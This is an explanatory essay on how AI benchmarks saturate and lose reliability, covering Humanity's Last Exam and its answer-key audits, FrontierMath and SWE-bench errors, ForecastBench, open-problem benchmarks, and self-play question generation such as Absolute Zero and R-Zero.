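Real progress is less smooth than the formula suggests. In Epoch AI's data, no model released by the end of July 2024 scored above 10% on OTIS Mock AIME. Then reasoning models arrived, and o3, released in April 2025, scored 84%, so the best scores rose through the benchmark's whole useful range in under nine months.

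### Lifetimes so far

The histories of individual benchmarks suggest large differences between the methods.

| Benchmark | Method | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLUE | Fixed | The best system passed the score for non-expert people in little more than a year |
| SuperGLUE | Fixed | Effectively saturated in about two years |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixed | OpenAI stopped using it after 18 months |
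| HellaSwag | Filtered | The best score rose from 47% to 85% in two months and reached 95% in just under four years |
| Adversarial NLI | Written against models | The best score in a 2026 comparison was 78%, about seven years after collection |
| LiveBench | Refreshed | The top five models were within 1.1 points of each other after about two years |
| Arena | Users' votes | The top score was still rising after three and a half years, but by small amounts |

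Adversarial NLI seems to have stayed useful longest, but this is weak evidence that writing questions to fool a model keeps a benchmark useful for longer. Developers rarely report scores on it, so they have had little reason to train for it, and the 2026 comparison left out the strongest models.

Filtered benchmarks may saturate faster than static ones. Shirali and colleagues cite a 2020 study of image classifiers by Taori and others as evidence of this. A likely reason is that the adversary's artificially low score makes a filtered benchmark look harder than it is when first published. The quick jump in HellaSwag scores fits this explanation, although RoBERTa was also a much better model than BERT.

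The table can't show which method works best, because the benchmarks test different skills and started in different years. AI has progressed much faster since 2024 than it did before. The table also uses several definitions of the end of a benchmark's life, from models matching human performance to OpenAI deciding to stop using the benchmark.

A fair comparison would randomly assign parts of a single pool of questions to different methods, produce tests with the same number of questions, and record how long each test could distinguish the top models. The closest experiments measured something else. Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned their question writers, but compared how useful the questions were for training. Phang and colleagues filtered the same datasets with 18 different models, but compared difficulty and rankings rather than how long the tests stayed useful. Akhtar and colleagues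 sorted benchmarks by whether experts, online workers or machines had produced them, but had no separate category for filtered questions or questions written against a model.

Researchers could do part of this comparison without waiting years for new models. They could take an old pool of questions, filter half of it with a model from that time, and run a series of later models on both halves. They could then use the models' release dates to work out which half stopped separating the best models sooner. This would work for filtering and for questions written against a model, but not for live benchmarks, whose main advantage is that their questions are newer than the models' training data.

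## When models outperform the people who write and check the questions

To keep a benchmark difficult for the best models, people have to write questions that those models fail, record the correct answers and check them. People can lose the ability to do one of these jobs and still be able to do another.

Suppose a chemist writes 200 questions in a narrow specialty and records the right answer to 180 of them and a wrong answer to the other 20. One model can answer 75% of such questions correctly and a newer one 95%, and neither makes the same mistakes as the chemist.

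| | Older model (75%) | Newer model (95%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that don't match the key | 65 | 29 |
| Key right, model wrong | 45 | 9 |
| Key wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Share that are failures on sound questions | 69% | 31% |

The chemist has still written nine sound questions that the newer model gets wrong. But the model is also marked wrong on another 20 because the answer key is wrong, and the chemist can't tell which are which. So people can still write hard questions for a model even when their own answers have become unreliable.

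A reviewer from a neighbouring field who could answer only 60% of the questions would score lower than even the older model. But reading a worked solution is often easier than finding one, so this reviewer may still catch many of the mistakes, given enough time.

### How Humanity's Last Exam was built

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) relied on experts for all of these jobs. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, and the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) gave a later account in *Nature* under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 experts at more than 500 institutions contributed questions. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

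Each contributor submitted a question, a short answer and a written explanation. The organisers first tested the question automatically on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. A multiple-choice question could go forward if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Reviewers with graduate degrees then suggested improvements, and the organisers and other experts chose the final set.

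Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that the models would get wrong, and about 13,000 succeeded. Reviewers cut these to about 6,000 candidates, and 2,500 questions went into the public set. The organisers kept a private set to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public questions. They paid $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship of the paper to everyone whose question they accepted.

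The experts could still write questions that models failed, since nearly one attempt in five succeeded, but the checking was weaker. Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to fully verify an explanation if doing so would take more than five minutes. That may be enough time to spot a vague question, but it is rarely enough to redo a graduate-level derivation or look up the anatomy of hummingbirds. The first stage also favoured questions with mistaken answers, as does any method that keeps only the questions that models fail.

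### From 8% to 74%

When HLE appeared, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, 8.0%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, under different test conditions.

| Published | Model | Score | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | All questions |
| January 2026 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | All questions, by then public |
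| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | Text-only questions, average of five runs |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 53% | Some questions passed to an older model |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | With tools |

The Center for AI Safety and its co-authors acknowledge that the earliest scores were low partly because they had kept only questions that leading models failed. Those models scored above zero mainly because their answers vary between attempts. The rise from 8% therefore overstates how much models improved in the first year.

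Claude Fable 5's June score may partly reflect answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had safeguards that made it decline some questions about biology and chemistry, and Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that ran the test, used a fallback option that could send those questions to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE and still set a record.

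Tools probably account for some of the 21 points between the last two rows, but measuring how many would require scores for the same model with and without tools. HLE's questions and answers have also been public since early 2025, so a newer model may have trained on them, and one with web access might find them during the test. Even so, contamination alone probably doesn't explain such a long and steady increase, since HLE scores have risen along with results in many other areas.

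### Auditing the answers

In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 30% of HLE's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. HLE's organisers, Phan and colleagues, estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the recorded answers overall and with 18% or more in biology, chemistry and health. Some of those experts may have been mistaken, so the rate of wrong answers could be lower.

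In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and explanation. Several models attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts then decided whether to keep it unchanged. Two separate groups of experts proposed repairs for the flawed questions, and the team's experts settled on a final version.

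Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Many revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scoring, so these figures don't mean that nearly three quarters of HLE's answers were wrong.

People can evidently lose the ability to check answers in one subject while keeping it in another. Among the mathematics questions that had not passed unchanged, the reviewers judged about 60% of the recorded answers right and 37% wrong, leaving few undecided. For such questions in physics, engineering and the humanities, they couldn't decide on roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers.

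Zhai and colleagues then compared models' scores on text-only questions before and after the revisions. "Changed questions" below are those with new text or a new answer. The last column is an estimate based on their totals. For most models, the overall gain was about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, so those questions must make up about 26% of the test.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after | Unchanged questions (estimate) |
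| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

The weaker models did much better on the changed questions, once corrected, than on the others. Grok got 43% of them right but only about 24% of the rest. A likely reason is that HLE rejected questions when the models gave the listed answer, so an easy question could get in only if its listed answer was wrong. The faulty questions were therefore probably easier on average than the sound ones.

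There are other possible reasons. The unchanged questions include the 689 unsettled ones, some of which must still have wrong answers. The team also consulted models while repairing questions, which could have biased some of the new answers towards those models tend to give.

At least one of the revisions is debatable. The question is about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asks how often pieces are accepted if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than always, because computer chips can round the same calculation differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always. Their answer is right about the algorithm, but the original fairly describes real hardware, so the question was ambiguous.

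HLE's makers responded to the criticism by releasing HLE-Rolling, a version that they update, and in September 2026 HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. The first two scores differ by 8 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 points, so HLE-Diamond clearly separates those models, but it can't separate the second and third, which are 0.9 points apart.

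This is good evidence that expert-written questions can still provide hard tests. If nearly all of HLE-Diamond's answers are right, the best model still fails about a fifth of its questions. But any refinement can also make a test easier. If organisers drop every question on which strong models disagree with the answer key, they remove some of the best questions along with the wrong answers.

### The arithmetic of wrong keys

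Suppose that a share *k* of a benchmark's recorded answers are wrong, that a model correctly answers a share *a* of the sound questions, and that it gives the same wrong answer as the key on a share *m* of the faulty ones. Wrong keys then account for this share of its marked failures:

*k*(1 − *m*) / [*k*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *k*)(1 − *a*)].

In the table, *k* is 5%, as in the earlier example with 50 faulty questions out of 1,000. The middle column keeps that example's assumption that the model never reproduces a wrong key, so *m* is zero.

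| Accuracy on sound questions | Share of failures from wrong keys, if the model never matches one | Share if it matches a fifth of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 8% |
| 90% | 34% | 30% |
| 99% | 84% | 81% |

HLE provides a rough check on the assumption. The seven models that Zhai and colleagues list scored between 8% and 20% on the questions that were later corrected. Some of those matches must have come from questions that had the right answer but faulty wording. So models probably match a wrong key less than a fifth of the time on this kind of test. The last column shows that matches at that rate hardly affect the result.

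The formula counts every failure on a faulty question, including those where the model would also have failed a corrected version. Questions that were later corrected made up about 35% of Gemini 3 Pro's failures on the original HLE. Correcting them removed only 13% of its failures, because it still got half of the corrected questions wrong. The two figures get closer as models improve, since a model that can answer 99% of the questions would get nearly all the corrected ones right.

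The assumption breaks down completely if a model has memorised the key, because it then reproduces the mistakes too.

### FrontierMath

Rushed reviews may not be the only cause of errors like those in HLE. FrontierMath was prepared far more carefully. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked its original problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

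A month later, after people had checked the flags, Epoch AI released a corrected version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had errors. Readers can also use the published counts to compare the main set with Tier 4, a smaller set of exceptionally difficult problems.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
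| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The hardest problems, those in Tier 4, were no more likely than the rest to have errors. But Epoch AI removed seven of the 19 faulty problems in that tier, compared with five of the 128 in the other tiers. Perhaps those seven would have taken too much work to repair, although a few may have been removed for some other defect.

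The 42% includes corrections of every kind, so it should not be used in the formula as the share of wrong answer keys. If a third of the keys had been wrong, as the first notice suggests, wrong keys would have been a serious problem long before a model mastered the benchmark. They would have caused half of the failures of a model that could solve 50% of the sound problems, and 83% of the failures of one that could solve 90%.

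FrontierMath is the clearest case of a benchmark with unreliable answers but questions that were still hard enough to test models. Mathematicians could still write problems that were hard for models, but the writers and reviewers missed errors that an AI-assisted review later found. Most of the faulty problems were worth keeping once corrected.

### SWE-bench

Checking a software task doesn't usually require more skill than the model has. The reviewer can read both the description and the tests, and has to judge whether the tests fit the description. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers examine each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems before it selected the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Its later audit still found flaws in about 82 of those 500.

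At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems in the later audit. OpenAI classed 35.5% as having tests that require details of one particular solution. One task is to make a diagram tool recognise type hints, which are notes in a program about what kind of data it uses. The tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description leaves out. In one of these, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, but the description covers only one.

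These are mistakes in turning old work into test questions, so better mathematicians or programmers wouldn't have prevented them. But the same arithmetic applies. When OpenAI published the audit, the best model scored 80.9%, failing about 95 tasks. If it failed all 82 flawed tasks, they made up about 86% of its failures.

But models do pass flawed tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. If the best model also passed 31 of the 82 flawed tasks, the other 51 made up only about 54% of its failures. The assumption that models never match a faulty key is therefore reasonable for HLE but poor for a benchmark made from public code.

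OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Software flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the set. OpenAI estimated from these reviews that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

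A score of 80.3% is about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. With the engineers' count of 249, it must have passed at least 105. Some of these passes were easy because the tests were so lax that an incomplete solution would pass. The agents counted 30 such tasks and the engineers about 69. By either count, that leaves at least 25 or so passes in which the model met requirements that were missing, misleading or too strict.

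*SWE-bench Pro is even worse* mentions a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. This is roughly consistent with OpenAI's figure, since unsolvable tasks are only one kind of broken task.

### Easy questions that models still miss

People can do all of these jobs without difficulty when the question is easy for a person and hard for a model. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) sought such questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 prompts in 136 groups of four closely related ones. One prompt requires the model to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

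The writers based their categories on failures people had posted on social media, then wrote new prompts. A prompt qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries in May or June 2026. It also had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a model's failure on it had to seem absurd.

The best five of the 18 models tested scored 96–98% on single tries, and each got at least one prompt right in every group of four related prompts. When a model had to get all four right, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues interpret this as a gap between what models can do and what they do reliably.

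A small error rate would produce most of that drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four prompts right 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. At 96% and 98% accuracy, the figures are 85% and 92%, close to the observed range. The stricter score is still informative for someone who wants to use a model in an automated process, where one error in four steps can ruin the result.

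The stricter score doesn't make the benchmark better at ranking models. If two models have single-try scores of 96% and 98%, the gap between them grows from two points to about seven when a model must succeed on all four prompts. But there are only 136 groups, so the standard error grows as well, and the gap is about 1.9 standard errors under both scores.

The study is direct evidence that people can still write questions that the best models fail. However, the prompts they wrote are only slightly hard. The panel of five models included a small, fast one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a question could qualify even if all the strongest models answered it correctly. By November the leading models got nearly all of the prompts right. Across the benchmark, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. People still have an advantage in writing questions that test it, which will last only as long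 as models perceive images less reliably than people do.

### Writing and checking with AI's help

Models can also help people with these jobs. In a later project from 2021, Bartolo and colleagues gave online workers a generative assistant that suggested reading comprehension questions while they tried to fool a model. The workers could accept, edit or reject each suggestion. The assistant made them more than 30% faster, and in the best arrangement they fooled the model over five times as often.

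Each question kept in Adversarial NLI took work to write and to check, and an assistant like this reduces only the writing. That was acceptable in reading comprehension, where anyone could find the answer in a short passage. If an assistant suggests a question about quantum chemistry, the person who accepts it may not know the answer. The assistant then leaves more questions for somebody to check, which is harder than writing them.

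AI's help with checking looks more valuable. In the example with the chemist, both models' answers differ from the key on all 20 questions where the key is wrong. The chemist has to recheck 65 questions using the older model's answers, but only 29 using the newer model's. As models improve, the answers marked wrong become a better guide to errors in the key.

A model's confidence can narrow the search further. Zhai and colleagues asked models how sure they were of each answer and calculated their calibration error, which is high when confidence and accuracy don't match. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. Apparently, the model had been confident in many answers that the original key counted as wrong, and it was often right.

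People made the final decisions in each audit, and they did more than approve the models' findings. On SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers identified 49 more broken tasks than the AI-assisted review. The two differed most on tests that were too lax, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of tasks and the agents for 4.1%.

Lax tests are easy to miss because they lead to passes, and most audits start from failures. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, examined only problems that its model had trouble solving. When models give the same wrong answer as the key, the error goes unnoticed. Corrections from audits of failures nearly always raise models' scores, even if the benchmark contains as many undeserved passes as undeserved failures. Auditors can estimate how many undeserved passes they are missing by also checking a random sample of the questions that models got right.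 That sample is of little use for questions the reviewers can't solve, unless the answers come with a proof, a measurement or something else they can verify.

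## Hard questions that need no person better than the model

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. People who could never solve a Sudoku can still confirm that a completed one follows the rules. Organisers can therefore test a model that outperforms them, as long as they choose the right kind of question. They can build a question backwards from its answer, ask about events that haven't happened yet, use unsolved problems, or have one model write questions for another.

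### Questions built from their answers

A question writer can multiply the prime numbers 53 and 61 to get 3,233, then ask which two primes have that product. The answer is certain because the writer chose it first. The difficulty comes from the arithmetic, since multiplying two primes is much faster than finding them from their product. A computer can multiply two 125-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but the team that factored a product of two such primes in 2020 used the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core.

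The writer can make a factoring question harder by adding digits, but this soon stops testing reasoning. Models that can run programs will all use similar factoring software, so a longer number mostly tests how much computing power they have. A better factoring method would also make numbers of every length easier to factor.

Software can build logic puzzles in the same way. It randomly assigns an owner, a pet and a drink to each house in a row, lists true clues, and then removes as many as it can while still leaving only one solution. Three houses with three properties each allow 216 arrangements, and five houses with five properties each allow almost 25 billion. When models can reliably solve puzzles of one size, the organisers can move to a larger size with almost no extra work. But developers can generate the same kind of puzzle for training, so the organisers will eventually need new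 kinds of puzzle as well as larger ones.

Computer programs offer more variety. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks in which a model writes a short program and picks an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The solver sees only the program and the output, and has to find an input that produces that output. For example, if the program adds the squares of a number's digits, the input 34 gives 25. An answer of 5 would also be correct, because the computer checks an answer by running the program on it.

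### Answers that arrive later

Forecasting questions have no answer when the organisers ask them, so the answer can't be in any model's training data. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, automated the whole cycle:

1. Every night, software collects questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. It also generates questions from databases, such as whether protests in Niger will increase by at least 10%.
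2. Every two weeks, it draws a new set, now 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. Developers get the questions 24 hours before their forecasts are due.
3. As events unfold, the software scores the forecasts. A dataset question can have up to eight deadlines, from a week to ten years away.
4. A new model joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, when enough of its questions have answers.

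The basic measure is the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

If an event really has an 80% chance, a forecast of 80% scores 0.16 on average and a forecast of 100% scores 0.20, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Even a perfect forecaster can't average zero, because the best possible average for an event with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 here.

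Models released in different years answer different questions, so the maintainers adjust each score for difficulty. On a market question, they subtract the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due from the forecaster's own Brier score. A forecaster who matches the market gets zero, and one who beats it gets a negative score.

### Models and expert forecasters

ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best model had 0.101, where lower is better. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger projected that models would catch up in November 2026.

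AI systems caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench a few months earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. On dataset questions alone, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in early results.

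Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is fair. The institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and plans a new human round for autumn 2026.

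More recent human results from the forecasting site Metaculus also suggest near parity. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every program.

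ForecastBench also shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline, so a model can do fairly well by copying it. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested 527 entries against the market price on the due date. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better. This comparison is slightly harsh because the entrants hadn't seen that price. But about three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard also did no better than the older price in their prompts.

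Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the market, with adjusted scores of −0.022 and −0.017. The market half of ForecastBench therefore mostly tests whether a forecaster can improve on a crowd's estimate. Without the market price, the benchmark's own test models did little better than always answering 50%.

The published scores are also hard to compare over time. The superforecasters' forecasts are fixed, but their score on the public scale (higher is better) fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. Dominus attributes the fall to the scale, which depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions so far.

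Future events are hard to predict and eventually provide the answers, so forecasting benchmarks won't run out of questions. But each result takes weeks, and the questions don't automatically get harder as models improve. About half of the market forecasts in the data were on questions priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little to predict. As forecasters improve, more of their remaining error is due to chance, and nobody knows how close they are to the best possible score.

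Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, suggests asking harder questions about how one event would affect another, such as how a Democratic election win would change the risk of a stock market crash. These questions may be more useful, but their answers can be only partly checked, because only one party wins and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

### Problems that nobody has solved

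A solution to an unsolved problem can't have leaked, and the people who tried the problem have failed to solve it. The organisers only need a reliable way to recognise a correct solution.

*UQ* (2025) uses unanswered questions from question-and-answer websites and has a model judge the proposed answers. The judge must attempt at least a partial solution, compare it with the proposed answer, and reject that answer if it is incomplete or contains an error. But a model that can't solve the problem may accept a convincing wrong answer, so people still have to confirm the answers it accepts.

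A computer program is a more reliable judge when the solution is an object whose properties the program can test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* has a checking program for each problem. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of +1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians had never found one, but a program can check all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude.

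According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four runs at every problem, with web search and up to a million output tokens (pieces of text) per run. A solution counts only after a program accepts it and a mathematician confirms it.

Like the answer keys of older benchmarks, the programs have needed repairs and replacements. When the set grew to 50 problems in July 2026, Epoch AI removed two because their programs might have rejected correct solutions. In September, it removed another because the smallest counterexample might be too large for the program to check.

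People also have to decide which problems matter. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes how AI proved a conjecture that mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 but could not prove. Epoch AI later removed the problem because it was not notable enough. That may be the right decision, but removing problems after AI has solved them makes AI's record look weaker, so it is best to decide whether a problem is notable enough before anyone knows who will solve it.

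Many important problems require a proof rather than an object. A proof checker such as Lean can verify the proof if the solver writes every step in a formal language. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 significant open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and required models to prove or disprove them in Lean. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

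*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems when given more attempts and larger budgets, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The scores are low partly because writing a formal proof takes so much work. When an OpenAI model solved a different Erdős problem, its ordinary proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. The problem must also be stated correctly in Lean, or a model could give a valid proof of the wrong statement.

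### How quickly the stock shrinks

Once someone publishes a solution, later models can learn it, so the problem is no longer a fair test for them. Some significant problems have already been solved. Epoch AI reports Bloom's rough estimate that, by August 2026, AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of the same calibre as the 68 in the benchmark. Epoch AI added the Hadamard matrix problem to its other set in February 2026 and marked it as solved less than six months later.

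Unsolved historical ciphers are running out even faster. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that people using AI solved most of the ciphers on one well-known list between mid-September and mid-October. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who maintains the list, expects some of the rest to remain unsolved for years because there is too little related material to help solve them.

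The problems left over may therefore be poor tests. Suppose a list has 100 ciphers, 20 of which are too short for anyone to establish a single correct reading. After models solve 70 of the others, 20 of the remaining 30 are impossible. A new model that solves none of the 30 may be no weaker than one that solves a few, and nobody can say in advance which ciphers are impossible.

Research also creates new problems. Brian thought a solution to his conjecture would be fairly likely to raise further questions. Unlike historians, who can't keep finding ciphers, mathematicians can keep posing problems, but it is harder to pose significant ones with solutions that a program can check. In September 2026, 652 of the 1,217 problems in Bloom's online catalogue of Erdős problems were still open, and Bloom selected only about a tenth of those for the benchmark.

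### Models that write questions for models

In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the questions. It proposed descriptions of topics, generated questions and answers for each, and revised the descriptions to meet goals such as greater difficulty. Models made 22% more errors on the resulting datasets than on existing benchmarks. The datasets also revealed specific weaknesses, such as Gemini Pro's poor knowledge of the Permian extinction.

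This method finds hard questions by searching many topics for those on which models answer least accurately. It works well if the model writing the questions is more accurate than the models it tests, or can look up facts that they can't. Otherwise, a search for high error rates will also find topics on which the question-writing model's own answers are wrong.

More recent methods train models to write harder questions as other models learn to solve them. One model, the setter, writes questions for another, the solver. In *Absolute Zero*, a single model plays both roles, and one loop works like this:

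1. The setter sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different one, consisting of a short program and an input.
2. The computer runs the program twice and discards it if it fails or gives two different outputs.
3. The solver sees part of the task and has to work out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find a suitable input, or write a program that fits some examples.
4. The solver tries several times, and the computer checks each answer.
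5. The setter's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a task that the solver gets right in two of eight tries earns 0.75. Tasks that the solver always or never gets right earn nothing.
6. Training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of task and answer that earned high rewards.

The program's output is the answer, so the setter doesn't need to know it. A model can therefore write tasks that it usually fails, and the recorded answers are still correct.

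### Why half-solved questions are the most informative

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward for tasks the solver rarely gets right. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards the setter by 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, where *p* is the solver's estimated success rate, so the reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time.

The reason is that the solver learns by comparing its attempts at the same question. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is no better attempt to learn from. The variance of a right-or-wrong result is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a right answer. This is the same expression as in the Brier score example, and it is largest when *p* is one half.

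| Solver's success rate | *p*(1 − *p*) | Chance that ten tries all have the same result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.2% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.048 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

In the one-parameter version of item response theory, a benchmark of a given length measures a model's ability most precisely when the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. A small increase in ability raises the chance of a correct answer, *p*, in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50%. If a model gets 98% of a benchmark's questions right, organisers need about 13 times as many questions to estimate its ability as precisely as they could with questions it gets right half the time.

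### Gains and declines

Both methods improved their models without human-written questions. The two groups used different tests, so the scores below can be compared only within each method.

| Method | Starting model | Average before | Average after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
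| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker, 3 billion | 26.6 | 29.3 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3, 4 billion | 42.6 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3, 8 billion | 48.6 | 53.7 |

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model levelled off on tasks like those it had trained on, while the larger two were still improving after 200 training steps. Huang and colleagues found that every model eventually got worse. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked in the first iteration, while one with 4 billion improved for three iterations and then declined sharply.

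Unlike Absolute Zero, R-Zero can't check answers by running a program, because its questions are mathematics problems written in words. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the answer key. Huang and colleagues keep questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match the key. But answers can disagree because a question is ambiguous rather than hard, and the most common answer can be wrong. Measured against a stronger model's answers, the accuracy of the answer keys fell from 79% in the first iteration to 63% in the third.

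The setter also starts to repeat itself. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), setters return to old kinds of question in later iterations and change the wording without changing the skill required. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that variety stopped growing early in training, around when solvers stopped improving. Randomly preventing the setter from using some words kept the questions varied and raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter solver by 4.4 points.

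Restoring variety helped, which is fairly good evidence that lack of variety is one cause of the plateau. Wrong answers are probably another. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes collapse as the normal result when a system fails to filter its training data or to tie its rewards to something outside the model. But the stall that Shirali and colleagues derived for repeated rounds can happen even when every label is correct.

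These systems' training questions would also be difficult to use as a benchmark, because a setter that works well keeps its solver's success rate roughly constant even as the solver improves. To measure progress, the organisers would have to run older versions of the solver on the new questions or estimate how much harder the questions had become.

### Targets for agents that improve themselves

Agents that rewrite their own code also need harder tests, because they use the scores to decide which changes to keep. The coding agent described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* keeps an archive of earlier versions, so it can return to one that scored lower but may lead to better successors. But it is tested on a fixed coding benchmark, and it can't change the procedure that maintains the archive and picks which version to modify next. *Hyperagents* (2026) argues that such fixed, hand-designed procedures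 limit how far improvements can build on each other.

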